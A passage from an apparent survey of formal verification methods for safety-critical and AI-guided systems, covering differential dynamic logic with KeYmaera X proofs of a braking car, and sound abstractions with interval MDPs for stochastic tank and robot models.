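Supporters of linear time reply that the time needed to check an LTL formula grows exponentially only with the formula's length, which is usually short. They can also point out that LTL can express strong fairness, and that a violation is always a single run, which an engineer can replay. "The case for readability" discusses how well people understand the formulas.

The dispute had practical consequences when the chip industry chose a standard specification language in the early 2000s. IBM proposed a branching-time language and Intel a linear-time one. The resulting standard, PSL, is mainly LTL with regular expressions and hardware features, plus an optional branching-time extension. Vardi, who is not a neutral judge because he helped develop Intel's language, calls this a political win for IBM and a technical win for Intel. He also quotes a 2009 email in which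 Edmund Clarke, one of CTL's inventors, wrote that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching-time logic.

Plain LTL was not adopted either, because Intel's engineers found it not expressive enough. It cannot express, for example, that a signal is on at every second step and may be on or off in between. Regular expressions can express this, and adding them leaves satisfiability PSPACE-complete. First-order logic over runs can express exactly the same properties as LTL, but deciding satisfiability in it can take time given by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the length of the formula. The difficulty of deciding satisfiability therefore depends on how concisely a logic can express properties as well as on which properties it can express, and some added expressiveness barely raises the worst-case complexity.

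For MDPs, the better choice between PCTL and LTL depends on the task. Checking that a property holds under every scheduler takes polynomial time with PCTL and can take doubly exponential time with LTL. But the problem of finding a strategy with memory is decidable for LTL and undecidable for PCTL.

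## The case for interactive proof

The restrictions in the last three sections are all there so that an algorithm can answer every question in a class. André Platzer and his colleagues give up such an algorithm to keep the rich language. They offer instead a *proof calculus*, a fixed set of rules for deriving true statements from other true statements. People and programs search for a proof together. The search may fail, but a small program can check any proof they find.

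A car approaching a red light shows why the richer language is useful. The car's position changes at a rate equal to its speed, and no rectangular automaton can express this relationship exactly. When the driver brakes, the speed starts to fall continuously from its current value. But an initialized rectangular automaton would have to reset the speed at that moment, and an o-minimal system would have to reset the position too.

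Platzer argues that the usual advantages of model checking, automation and counterexamples, count for less with hybrid systems. Exhaustive search generally doesn't terminate, and the approximations that make it terminate can produce counterexamples that the original model does not allow. But a designer often knows why a system is safe, and an interactive prover can use that knowledge.

### Hybrid programs

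Platzer's language is *differential dynamic logic*, or dL. Its world models are *hybrid programs*, which are built from six constructs. In the table, x′ is the rate of change of x, and α and β are smaller programs.

| Program | What a run does |
|---|---|
| x := e | gives x the value of e |
| ?Q | continues if Q is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | follows the differential equation for any length of time while Q holds |
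| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α; β | runs α, then β |
| α\* | repeats α any number of times, including zero |

Suppose a car is at position x with speed v, and the stop line is at m. The controller can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate b, and it makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The program is

(((?test; a := A) ∪ a := −b); t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})\*

In each round the controller either accelerates, if the test allows it, or brakes. The clock t then resets to zero, and the car moves for at most ε seconds without rolling backwards.

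The controller may brake even when the test would let it accelerate. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends deliberately leaving choices open like this. A real controller's decision may depend on the gear, the engine speed and the passengers' comfort, but a proof that covers both choices can leave these factors out. The same proof applies to a neural network that drives the car, provided the network accelerates only when the test allows.

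### Statements about every run

The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. Because continuous motion may stop at any moment, "after every run" includes every moment along the way. A safety claim usually has the form "start → [α]safe", so for the car it is

start → [car] x ≤ m

One formula can also contain several programs. For example, [α]⟨β⟩P means that after every run of α, some run of β leads to P. Another can express the claim that if braking at once would keep the car behind the line, the full controller keeps it there too.

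The proof rules take a program apart:

| To prove P after every run of | it is enough to prove |
|---|---|
| x := e | P with e in place of x |
| ?Q | that Q implies P |
| α ∪ β | P after every run of α, and P after every run of β |
| α; β | that after every run of α, [β]P holds |
| x′ = f(x) | P at every time t ≥ 0 along the solution |
| α\* | that some condition J holds at the start, survives one run of α, and implies P |

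The first four rules are mechanical, and each leaves smaller programs to deal with. The last two require insight, because someone has to solve the differential equation or find a way around it, and think of the loop invariant J.

### The braking car

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s² and react within 0.5 seconds. If it brakes at once, it stops after v²/(2b) = 100/8 = 12.5 metres.

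If it accelerates, half a second may pass before the next decision, during which it covers 10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres and reaches 11 m/s. It then needs 121/8 = 15.125 metres to stop, so it may accelerate only if at least 20.375 metres remain.

The same steps with letters give

m − x ≥ vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b)

Multiplying by 2b and collecting terms turns this into the test that the controller needs:

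2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 163, and 163/8 = 20.375. If the reaction time were zero, the answer would be 12.5 metres again. With a reaction time of one second, it would be 29 metres.

The obvious candidate for the loop invariant, x ≤ m, does not work. A car one metre before the line at 10 m/s satisfies it and is about to cross. The invariant that works is

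J: v² ≤ 2b(m − x)

which means that the car could still stop in time by braking now. The proof assumes J at the start and has three more steps:

- **Braking preserves J.** While the car brakes, v² changes at rate −2bv, and so does 2b(m − x). The gap between the two sides stays the same.
- **Accelerating preserves J.** After t seconds of acceleration, J requires that 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2tv), where x and v are the values when the controller made its decision. The right-hand side grows with t, and t never exceeds ε, so the test guarantees this.
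- **J implies safety.** Since v² is never negative and b is positive, m − x cannot be negative either.

The theorem contains no numbers, so it covers every car that fits the equations, whatever its brakes and reaction time. Platzer also proves that J is exact, meaning that for a car that is not moving backwards, J holds if and only if braking immediately keeps the car behind the line.

The survey misprints the test, with x − m in place of m − x. The printed test fails whenever the car is before the line, so the car can only brake. The safety theorem is still true of this car, so an engineer who checked only that theorem would not notice the mistake. To catch it, she would need to try to prove a second theorem with ⟨ ⟩, for example that a car standing 100 metres from the line can move forward.

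### Motion without a solution

The car's equation has a simple solution, but many equations have solutions that polynomials can't express. For example, x′ = y and y′ = −x describe a point circling the origin, and their solution uses sine and cosine. But we can show without solving the equations that the point's distance from the origin never changes, because the rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy + 2y(−x) = 0.

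A *differential invariant* is a condition that one can prove this way. The prover takes the rates of change from the equation and checks that they never make the condition false. For a condition of the form f ≥ 0, it is enough that the rate of change of f is never negative. The braking step above is an example.

Checking the rates only at points where the condition already holds can lead to proofs of false statements. Take x′ = 1 and y′ = y, with the condition −(x − y)² ≥ 0, which means x = y. The left-hand side changes at rate −2(x − y)(1 − y), which is zero whenever x = y, so this check would prove that x and y stay equal forever if they start equal. But if both start at 2, x grows at rate 1 and y at rate 2, so they separate immediately. Mistakes of this kind have occurred in real methods. Bohrer (2022), in *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X*, notes that many of the techniques used there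 had predecessors that turned out to be unsound.

Some proofs need a *differential cut*, which means proving one fact about the motion and then using it to prove another. In an example adapted from Platzer, x′ = (x − 3)⁴ + y⁵ and y′ = y², where x starts at −1 or above and y starts at 0 or above. We want to show that x never falls below −1, but x could fall if y were negative. Because y² is never negative, y never decreases, so y ≥ 0 is a differential invariant. This means x′ is never negative either, so x stays at −1 or above.

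Gerhard Gentzen showed that a proof in ordinary logic never strictly needs intermediate lemmas, although it may be much longer without them. But Platzer proves that some true properties of differential equations cannot be proved in his calculus without differential cuts, which serve as intermediate lemmas about those equations.

Other proofs need a *ghost*, an extra variable that describes nothing in the world. Suppose the concentration x of a drug in the blood follows x′ = −x, and we want to show that it never reaches zero. The rate of change is negative, so x > 0 is not a differential invariant by itself. Now add a variable y with y′ = y/2, and choose its starting value so that xy² = 1. The rate of change of xy² is

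−xy² + 2xy(y/2) = 0

so the product remains 1, and x can never be zero. Platzer proves that ghosts make further properties provable, even when cuts are available. The new equation must have a solution for as long as the old one does. A ghost with y′ = y² that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one time unit, so the proof would miss everything that happens later.

Platzer and Tan showed in 2018 that, for polynomial differential equations, dL can prove every true invariant expressible in real arithmetic and disprove every false one. An algorithm can decide whether a candidate is an invariant, so checking one no longer requires a search for an argument. Finding a candidate is still difficult, as it is with controllers for hidden states, where checking is also decidable.

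### Relative completeness

A calculus is complete if it can prove every true statement. The dL calculus is sound, but no sound calculus for dL can be complete. If a sound and complete calculus existed, a program could search its proofs, shortest first, until it found a proof of a given reachability claim or of its negation. The program would then decide reachability, which no program can do.

Platzer's argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which applies to dL because dL can express the arithmetic of natural numbers. A program that starts at 0 and adds 1 any number of times reaches exactly the natural numbers. Differential equations alone can also define them, because a sine wave crosses zero at evenly spaced points, which can stand for the natural numbers.

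Platzer proves that dL is complete *relative to* differential equations. If an oracle supplied every true first-order formula built from statements of the form "along this differential equation, P always holds", the dL rules could derive every true dL formula. This does not contradict undecidability, because no algorithm can replace the oracle. A companion theorem gives the same result with discrete programs in place of differential equations.

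The theorem shows that the rules lack nothing needed to combine discrete jumps with continuous motion. An engineer who gets stuck on a true claim needs a fact about a differential equation, not a new rule for hybrid systems. The theorem also implies that every true safety claim about a loop has an invariant that dL can express. But real arithmetic may not be able to express that invariant, in which case Platzer and Tan's result does not apply. The theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof, and it is much weaker than decidability because it guarantees a proof only when all the necessary facts are already available.

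### Real arithmetic

Once the rules have removed every program from a formula, the result is a statement about real numbers, built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "for all" and "there exists". Alfred Tarski proved that such statements are decidable. The corresponding statements about whole numbers are undecidable, but this doesn't carry over to the reals, because no formula of real arithmetic can define the set of whole numbers. As in the o-minimal theories above, any set of real numbers that such a formula defines consists of finitely many points and intervals.

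Tarski's method is *quantifier elimination*, which replaces a formula with an equivalent one that has no "for all" or "there exists". For example, "there exists an x such that x² + px + q = 0" becomes p² − 4q ≥ 0.

The method can also find missing assumptions. Suppose an engineer tries to prove that a braking car always stays behind the line, and assumes only that it starts behind the line and is not moving backwards. The rules reduce the claim to

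x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m for all t ≥ 0

Eliminating t gives v² ≤ 2b(m − x). This does not follow from her assumptions, because the car may be going too fast. The failed proof therefore reveals the condition she forgot, which is also the loop invariant J.

The drawback is the running time, which is doubly exponential in the worst case. If a problem with n variables takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, each additional variable squares the number of steps. Five variables take about 4 billion steps, and six take about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Mitsch, Passmore and Platzer (2014) report in *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* that models often have tens or even hundreds of real variables, and that arithmetic is "commonly the bottleneck" in nontrivial proofs. A proof about an undecidable class of systems can therefore stall on the arithmetic, even though that step is decidable.

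People can often get past this point by removing assumptions that the arithmetic does not need or by splitting it into cases. Mitsch and colleagues built Sphinx, a toolset that lets people share this work. A user who gets stuck marks the open goal and creates a task for it. A specialist in real algebra then proves the goal, perhaps with a different program, and returns the proof.

### KeYmaera X and its core

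The main tool for dL is the theorem prover KeYmaera X. A user clicks on part of a formula to apply a rule, or runs a *tactic*, a program that tries many rules. Users have verified ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X, discussed in a later section.

All of this depends on a core of fewer than 2,000 lines of code, which holds the axioms as plain formulas and a mechanism for substituting concrete programs and conditions into them. Only the core can create or change a proof object (Mitsch, 2021, *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*). Tactics, invariant search and the user interface are outside the core and must use it for each step, so a bug in a tactic can waste time but cannot produce a false theorem. Researchers have also checked the soundness of the calculus in two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq.

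The 2,000 lines don't include the arithmetic, however. KeYmaera X sends that to Mathematica or Z3, which are far larger programs, and normally accepts their answers. For some formulas, a solver can supply a certificate. For instance, x² − 2x + 2 is always positive because it equals (x − 1)² + 1, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out. According to Platzer, such certificates work in practice only for problems of medium complexity.

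Bohrer's reactor study gives an idea of how much work is left for people. It contains eight models, four of a reactor that heats up as two chemicals combine and four of a reversible reaction:

| Claim | What the proof needed beyond the default automation |
|---|---|
| The reactor conserves energy | nothing |
| An on–off controller prevents overheating at a constant reaction rate | one cut |
| The same, if the reaction speeds up as the temperature rises | three cuts and a factor calculated by hand |
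| The same, if the rate also depends on the remaining chemicals | a stronger loop invariant and another cut |
| The first chemical never exceeds its starting amount | nothing |
| The reversible reaction never quite reaches equilibrium | several cuts |
| It comes as close to equilibrium as desired | a minimum rate of progress |
| It then stays that close | a combination of the previous kinds of argument |

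The controller works like the one in the car. It predicts the temperature until its next decision and switches the reaction off if the prediction is too high. In the third model, the proof must show that a polynomial bound stays above the true temperature. Bohrer uses a rule that serves the same purpose as a ghost. It allows a positive quantity to shrink, as long as it shrinks no faster than some factor times the quantity itself. KeYmaera X did not find a suitable factor, but Bohrer found one with some algebra, and the tool completed the rest of the proof.

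The easier proof makes the controller more conservative. The temperature in this model grows exponentially, by about 65% over the longest interval between decisions, but the polynomial bound allows for growth of 100%. The controller therefore switches off at half the maximum temperature, although it could safely wait until about 61% of the maximum.

KeYmaera X also accepts only polynomial differential equations. In real reactors the reaction rate depends exponentially on temperature, so Bohrer had to use a linear approximation. The language is much richer than the decidable classes, but this model still simplifies the physics to fit the tool.

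### Hybrid Hoare logic and Isabelle

Other provers divide the work differently. *HHLPy* (Sheng, Bentkamp and Zhan, 2022) verifies models written in a related language, in which continuous motion always runs until it reaches a stated boundary. Simulink, which many engineers already use to design controllers, treats motion the same way, so existing software can translate their designs into this language. The user writes invariants into the model and may name a proof rule for each. The tool then computes arithmetic conditions and sends them to a solver.

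In one example, a cruise control should keep a car's speed between 13.5 and 16.5 m/s. The controller stores a running total I of past errors. Starting from v = 14 and I = 700, the invariant is

1.3(I − 750)² − 198(I − 750)(v − 15) + 12192(v − 15)² ≤ 5542

Few people would guess this, but Sheng and colleagues obtained it from the standard theory of linear systems. It describes an ellipse with the starting state on its edge and implies that the speed stays within about 1.1 m/s of 15 m/s. HHLPy generated seven conditions, and Z3 proved them all.

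Sheng and colleagues also translated KeYmaera X's own benchmarks, with these results:

| Tool and help provided | Basic problems solved (of 60) | Nonlinear problems solved (of 141) |
|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X with detailed proof scripts | 58 | 108 |
| KeYmaera X with invariants only | 55 | 95 |
| HHLPy with invariants and some rules | 50 | 103 |

HHLPy failed to prove ten of the basic problems, but eight of those use features its language lacks, so the gap between the tools is smaller than the first column suggests. HHLPy needed only a couple of annotations per problem. But it has no small core like that of KeYmaera X, so a user must also trust the Python code that generates the conditions.

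An earlier tool for the same family of languages runs inside Isabelle, a general-purpose proof assistant, and researchers have also built a Hoare logic for dL there. Isabelle can express far more mathematics than dL can. Sheng and colleagues say this comes with a steep learning curve, and they contrast Isabelle with KeYmaera X, which has menus and specialised automation.

### Adding randomness

Nondeterminism in dL can represent unknown choices but not measured probabilities, so Platzer has extended the logic to stochastic hybrid systems. In the extended logic, running a program has a random result, so a formula is no longer simply true or false in a given state. He calls the additions to the proof rules surprisingly moderate.

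The theorems are weaker, though, because a proof about a noisy system can usually only bound the probability of failure. To do this for the car, a prover can look for a quantity that is never negative and whose expected value never rises. If the quantity starts at 1 and must reach 100 before the car can cross the line, the probability of crossing is at most 1%. This quantity replaces the invariant J. The reactor proofs and benchmarks above contain no randomness, so they provide no evidence about how hard such a quantity is to find.

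Platzer has also extended dL to systems with any number of interacting cars, which may appear and disappear. The state of such a system has no fixed number of dimensions, so the extension is a step toward the infinite-dimensional models that Dalrymple wants.

### The labour of experts

Critics can reasonably ask who will do all this work. Mitsch and colleagues write that serious projects may need specialists in robotics, control theory, logic and real algebra. Power grids and hospitals are far more complicated than a reactor with two chemicals, and their models will change often.

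Part of the case for interactive proof is that one proof can cover many systems. Bohrer's proofs use symbols for the coefficients, so they apply to any reaction that fits the equations without new proof work. Automatic tools that compute reachable states often check one set of numbers, for a limited time, or use a conservative approximation of the motion. An engineer who needs an answer for just one reactor may still prefer these tools because they take less effort to use.

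Automation has also improved. In 2014, KeYmaera's procedures for computing invariants could fail in practice, and users had to step in. By 2022, Bohrer could prove two of the eight claims automatically, and the tool completed most of the remaining steps once it had the right cuts. But the benchmark figures are weaker evidence of this improvement than they seem, because KeYmaera X solved 95 of the 141 nonlinear problems when people had already written down the invariants, which takes the most insight.

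Machines can search for the invariants, because the small core checks the proof whether an invariant comes from an engineer, a search program or a language model. "Whether worst-case theorems limit practice" examines how well machines now find them.

Even with better automation, engineers using interactive proof would often have to work out for themselves why a proof attempt failed, which is a disadvantage compared with the decidable classes. The system may be unsafe, the invariant may be wrong, or the arithmetic may need more time.

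## The case for abstraction

Supporters of abstraction keep the rich model but prove safety on a simpler one. This works if a theorem guarantees that the rich model is safe whenever the simpler one is. With interactive proof, by contrast, people help to prove safety on the rich model itself.

Two of the simplified models above work this way. The region graph of a timed automaton keeps everything that matters for reachability. The initialized rectangular model of the tank allows behaviour that the real tank doesn't have, but safety proofs for the model still apply to the tank.

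### Simulation and sound abstraction

A *simulation relation* links states of the detailed model to states of the simple one. If it links a detailed state x to a simple state a, then for every step from x to x′, the simple model must have a step from a to some a′ linked to x′. The simple model can therefore match every run of the detailed model. A *bisimulation* also requires the same condition in the other direction, so neither model has behaviour that the other lacks.

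An *approximate bisimulation* only requires the models to stay close. Linked states may differ by up to ε in the quantities that matter, and each step in either model must have a matching step in the other that keeps the states within that tolerance. If ε is 2 centimetres and the tank is 40 centimetres deep, proving that the level in the simple model stays below 38 centimetres is enough to show that the tank does not overflow in the detailed model.

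In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) call an abstraction *complete* if a controller meets a specification on the abstraction exactly when it does so on the original system. An abstraction is *sound* if success on the abstraction implies success on the original system, but not the reverse. A controller may therefore exist for the original system even if none works on a sound abstraction.

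Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction of a probabilistic model as a set of abstract states, a relation that links each detailed state to the abstract states describing it, and a rule for how the abstract states evolve. Starting from a detailed state, one can get an abstract description of the next moment either by running the detailed model for a step and translating the result, or by translating first and then running the abstract model. The abstraction is sound if the second method covers everything the first can produce, even if it also covers more.

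Safety transfers from the simple model to the detailed one because every run of the detailed model has a matching run, step by step, in the simple model. If a detailed run ended in an accident, the matching run would end in an abstract state that covers the accident. The modeller has to mark every such abstract state as unsafe. So if the simple model can't reach an unsafe state, the detailed model can't have an accident.

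Unlike a proof, a counterexample in the simple model may not carry over to the detailed one. Suppose a controller reads the level of a 40-centimetre tank once a minute and runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is below 36. The pump adds at most 3 centimetres a minute, so the tank never overflows. A simple model might divide the level into 10-centimetre cells. In the cell from 30 to 40, the pump may be running, because some of these levels are below 36. The level may also be 39, so the simple model allows the pump to add 3 centimetres and overflow the tank. This overflow combines the pump setting for one level with the height of another. Verification researchers call such a counterexample *spurious*.

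### A tank with two cells

For random systems, an approximate match may also have a small probability of failing at each step. If that probability is 0.1%, the probability of failure within 1,000 steps can reach 63%. In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) note that bounds that accumulate errors this way can become too conservative for long-running specifications. Many researchers therefore build the error into the simple model by giving each transition a range of probabilities. This produces an *interval MDP*, or an interval Markov chain if there are no actions to choose.

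A rainwater tank is 40 centimetres deep. Each day the household uses half the water, and rain then adds between 0 and 30 centimetres, with every amount equally likely. An engineer wants to know the probability that the tank will not overflow over two days.

She first divides the levels into two cells, "low" from 0 to 20 centimetres and "high" from 20 to 40, and adds a state for overflow. Next, she finds the lowest and highest probability of each transition over all the levels in a cell, which is the standard construction that Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, describe. From a low level x, the tank ends the day low if less than 20 − x/2 centimetres of rain falls. The probability of this is (20 − x/2)/30, which is 2/3 for an empty tank and 1/3 for a level of 20. The other transitions work the same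 way:

| From | To low | To high | To overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 |
| High | 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 to 1/3 |

To get a lower bound, she assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within these ranges, and may pick new ones each day. She works backwards from the end. With one day left, a low tank is certain to be safe, and a high tank is safe with probability at least 2/3. With two days left, the worst case for a low tank is a probability of 2/3 of becoming high, so the tank is safe with probability at least

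1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 7/9, or about 78%

For an upper bound, she picks the best probabilities instead. A high tank then never overflows, and the bound is 100%.

For larger models, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains a simple algorithm for finding the worst probabilities. It sorts the possible next cells by safety, gives each its minimum probability, and then assigns the remaining probability starting with the least safe cell. If a controller can act, for example by opening a drain, the algorithm chooses the action with the best lower bound in each cell, which gives the engineer both a controller and a guarantee for it.

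In this example, we can also calculate the exact probability that a tank starting at level x overflows within two days, which is (x/2 + 10)²/3600. A tank that starts low is safe with a probability between 88.9% and 97.2%, depending on its level. The bounds of 78% and 100% are correct but loose, because the lower bound is calculated as if the tank stood at 20 centimetres on the first day and 40 on the second. With four cells of 10 centimetres, the lower bound rises to 89% for a tank that starts below 10 centimetres and to 83% for one that starts between 10 and 20.

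*Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) notes that an abstraction is always sound if every transition probability can range from 0 to 1, but such an abstraction proves nothing useful. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) proves that any discrete-time system with continuous states has a better abstraction, an interval Markov chain whose bounds contain the true probability and stay within those of a slightly disturbed version of the system, however small the disturbance. The theorem does not guarantee that the chain is small enough to compute with.

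### A trillion cells

A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions take six numbers. With 100 cells per dimension, the abstraction has 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. A plain interval MDP stores two bounds for every pair of cells, so each action could require 2 × 10²⁴ numbers. Barrier certificates, which the next section discusses, don't require partitioning the state space.

Using fewer cells makes the bounds looser. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, measured this on a simple wheeled robot with three state variables that had to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. All their abstractions had 27,001 states, and they also divided the random noise into pieces:

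| Abstraction | Pieces of noise | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | 37 | 4.8% | 86.6% |
| Interval MDP | 101 | 47.9% | 88.0% |
| Set-valued MDP | 37 | 41.1% | 91.3% |
| Set-valued MDP | 101 | 70.7% | 90.9% |

The third column gives proven lower bounds, averaged over 100 starting cells, and the last gives estimates from random runs. In the first row, the robot usually succeeds, but the proof provides almost no assurance that it will.

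An interval MDP loses information because it bounds the probability of each next cell separately. Suppose that with probability one fifth the noise carries the robot into one of two neighbouring cells. Neither cell is certain to get any of this probability, so both have a lower bound of zero, and the adversary may give both of them zero at once. In a *set-valued MDP*, the pair of cells receives exactly one fifth, and the adversary decides only how to divide it between them. The first and third rows show how much this helps when the cells and the pieces of noise are the same.

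Mathiesen and colleagues reduce the memory instead. If the noise in each dimension is independent, the model only has to store probabilities for each dimension separately. With eight cells in each of six dimensions, this means about 50 ranges per state instead of 262,144. They tested linear systems without control inputs over ten steps:

| State variables | States | Memory for a plain interval MDP | Memory for their method | Time to compute the bounds | Average guaranteed safety |
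|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 262,144 | 1.1 TB | 237 MB | 6 minutes | 95.8% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 70.4 TB | 2.3 GB | 3.9 hours | 95.2% |

These reductions are large, but eight cells per dimension is very coarse. The method also worked much less well on a harder problem, a cart that balances a pole, with a neural network describing its motion. There, 192,000 states gave an average guarantee of only 0.4%.

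The search itself is often fast once the model fits in memory. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) tested models with up to tens of millions of transitions. The largest took 30 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 1,235 seconds in the established model checker PRISM.

### Splitting cells and splitting systems

A uniform grid wastes most of its cells on places where precision doesn't matter. In *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, the verifier starts with a coarse model and uses each spurious counterexample to decide where to split it:

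1. Search the simple model for a failure. If there is none, the detailed model is safe.
2. If the search finds a failure, try to replay it in the detailed model. If the replay succeeds, the failure is real.
3. If the replay fails, split the cell that combined incompatible behaviour, and start again.

In the pump example, an overflow can happen only if the pump is running when the level is above 37, but the controller stops the pump at 36. The verifier therefore splits the cell from 30 to 40 at 36. Below 36, the pump can raise the level to at most 39, and at 36 or above, the pump is off. The search then finds no overflow, so one extra cell completes the proof. For an undecidable class of systems, however, this loop may split cells forever.

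In a probabilistic model, one run is rarely enough to show that a bound fails, since the failure may come from the combined probability of many unlikely runs. The verifier can instead split the cells that contribute most to the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides the system rather than its states. Suppose the roof tank feeds a second tank in the cellar. One engineer proves that the roof tank never releases more than 5 litres a minute. Another proves that the cellar tank never overflows if it receives at most 5 litres a minute. Together, these proofs show that the cellar tank never overflows, and neither engineer needs a model of both tanks. At 100 cells per dimension, a system with six variables has a trillion cells. If it splits into two parts with three variables each, the total falls to 2 × 100³, or two million.

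The argument can become circular if each tank's guarantee also depends on the other's. It is still valid if both guarantees hold at the start and each depends only on what the other tank did in earlier steps. The engineers can then prove both by induction over time.

The drawback is that an assumption must cover the worst case. In Dalrymple's example of an epidemic that affects the power grid, the modeller of the epidemic could guarantee a maximum demand and a minimum number of healthy engineers. A grid that copes with both extremes at once is safe, whereas an average forecast could miss the danger of the two coinciding. But they may never occur in the same week, and the grid operator would then pay for unnecessary reserves. Nazeri and colleagues note that the benefit of splitting a system depends on the size of its parts, the connections between them and the type of specification.

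### People as sets of behaviours

The nondeterministic models of people mentioned earlier are also abstractions. For example, "A pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres a second" is a model anyone can judge, and it is sound as long as no pedestrian moves faster than that. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

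A calculation shows why such a model may leave a car barely able to move. Suppose a car four metres long approaches a pedestrian on the pavement. The car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², so at speed v it needs v/2 + v²/8 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is further away than this, the car can stop in time. If the car is closer, it has to keep going and clear the spot before the pedestrian gets there. In the worst case, the car is only just too close to stop, and clearing the spot takes

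(v/2 + v²/8 + 4)/v = 1/2 + v/8 + 4/v seconds

This is at least 1.9 seconds at any speed, because a slower car takes longer to pass the spot and a faster car has to commit to passing from farther away. The pedestrian can walk 3.8 metres in that time, so no steady speed is provably safe if anyone stands within 3.8 metres of the car's path. On many streets that includes everybody on the nearer pavement, and the car would have to wait until they left.

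A finer partition would not help here, because the looseness comes from the model of the pedestrian. The modeller could assume that nobody steps out directly in front of a moving car. The car can then drive, but the proof no longer covers a child chasing a ball. She could instead use a set of probabilistic behaviours. If each pedestrian steps out with a probability of at most one in a million, a car that passes 1,000 of them a day has a risk of at most 0.1% per day. The calculation is a proof, but one in a million is an estimate, and the guarantee may fail if the true probability is higher.

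### Abstractions learned from data

Often there is no detailed model to simplify, so researchers also build abstractions directly from observations. Nazeri and colleagues record many transitions of the real system, each with a state, an action and the next state. They count how often each coordinate of the next state falls into each interval, and turn the counts into ranges of probabilities. They then use a known Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the system's response can change between nearby states, to make the ranges valid for every point in a cell.

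They treat each coordinate separately, much like Mathiesen and colleagues, so they have far fewer ranges to estimate and each range is narrower. If the total chance of an error must stay below 1%, each of a million ranges can have only about a one in a hundred million chance of being wrong, and a range that reliable has to be wide. With fewer ranges, each can have a larger chance of being wrong, so it can be narrower. On examples with up to four dimensions, the guaranteed probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with an interval MDP that did not separate the coordinates.

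The result is weaker than an ordinary proof. At 99% confidence, at most about one in a hundred datasets collected this way would lead to a wrong guarantee, and the engineer can't tell whether hers is one of them. The method also assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent and that the Lipschitz bound is correct. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) likewise assumes a known Lipschitz bound for unknown nonlinear systems. A finite set of observations cannot prove such a bound, because the system may react more sharply between the observed points.

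When a neural network learns the world model, researchers can measure its error with a *bisimulation metric*, which bounds how much two states differ in their rewards and transition probabilities. A model checker can prove that a policy is safe in the learned model, and the measured error limits how far the real environment can deviate from this result. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) considers current estimates of this error conservative and often static, because they assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has already explored every state.

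In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The model's average error can still look small because the shortcut is rare in the data. He proposes to estimate the error separately for each part of the environment, update it as the robot learns, and treat the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data. The proposal is a research agenda and has not been tested. Even if it works, the error bound will be only as reliable as the data used to estimate it.

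### The smallest adequate world model

A modeller can also leave out whatever makes no difference to the AI agent under test. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study how small a world model can be while remaining indistinguishable from a full simulation to any agent, however intelligent. This depends only on the agent's possible actions, the outcomes that reach it, and the probabilities of those outcomes for each sequence of actions. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri call these three things together the agent's *interface*.

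Suppose an agent manages ten identical tanks, each full or empty, and can see only how many are full. If its actions also treat all the tanks alike, the model doesn't need to record which tanks are full. It can use 11 states, one for each possible number of full tanks, instead of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

Rosas and colleagues show that merging states that behave alike, known as bisimulation, does not always produce the smallest model. Some models can be made smaller still by allowing negative "probabilities" for their internal transitions. The outcomes keep their ordinary probabilities, but people can't interpret the internal states because they no longer correspond to situations that the world could be in. However, some models have a state that an agent could work out in real time from its own history. For a given interface, all such models reduce to the same smallest one, the *ε-transducer*.

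These reductions are exact, so they add no estimation error. But people have to audit a world model before they can trust a proof about it, so a slightly larger model with meaningful states is probably better for safety.

A small model may also leave out the harm. If one of the ten tanks leaks into a neighbour's flat and the agent gets no signal of it, the damage is outside the agent's interface, and the smallest model omits it. A verifier could then prove that the agent is safe in a model that doesn't include the neighbour. The modeller has to add every harm in the specification to the list of outcomes before simplifying anything, even if the agent will never observe it.

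## The case for weaker guarantees

Another way to keep a rich model is to ask an easier question about it. An engineer may not need the exact probability that a tank overflows if she can prove it is below one in a million. If that is too hard, she can accept an answer with a small tolerance, or an estimate from random runs of the model.

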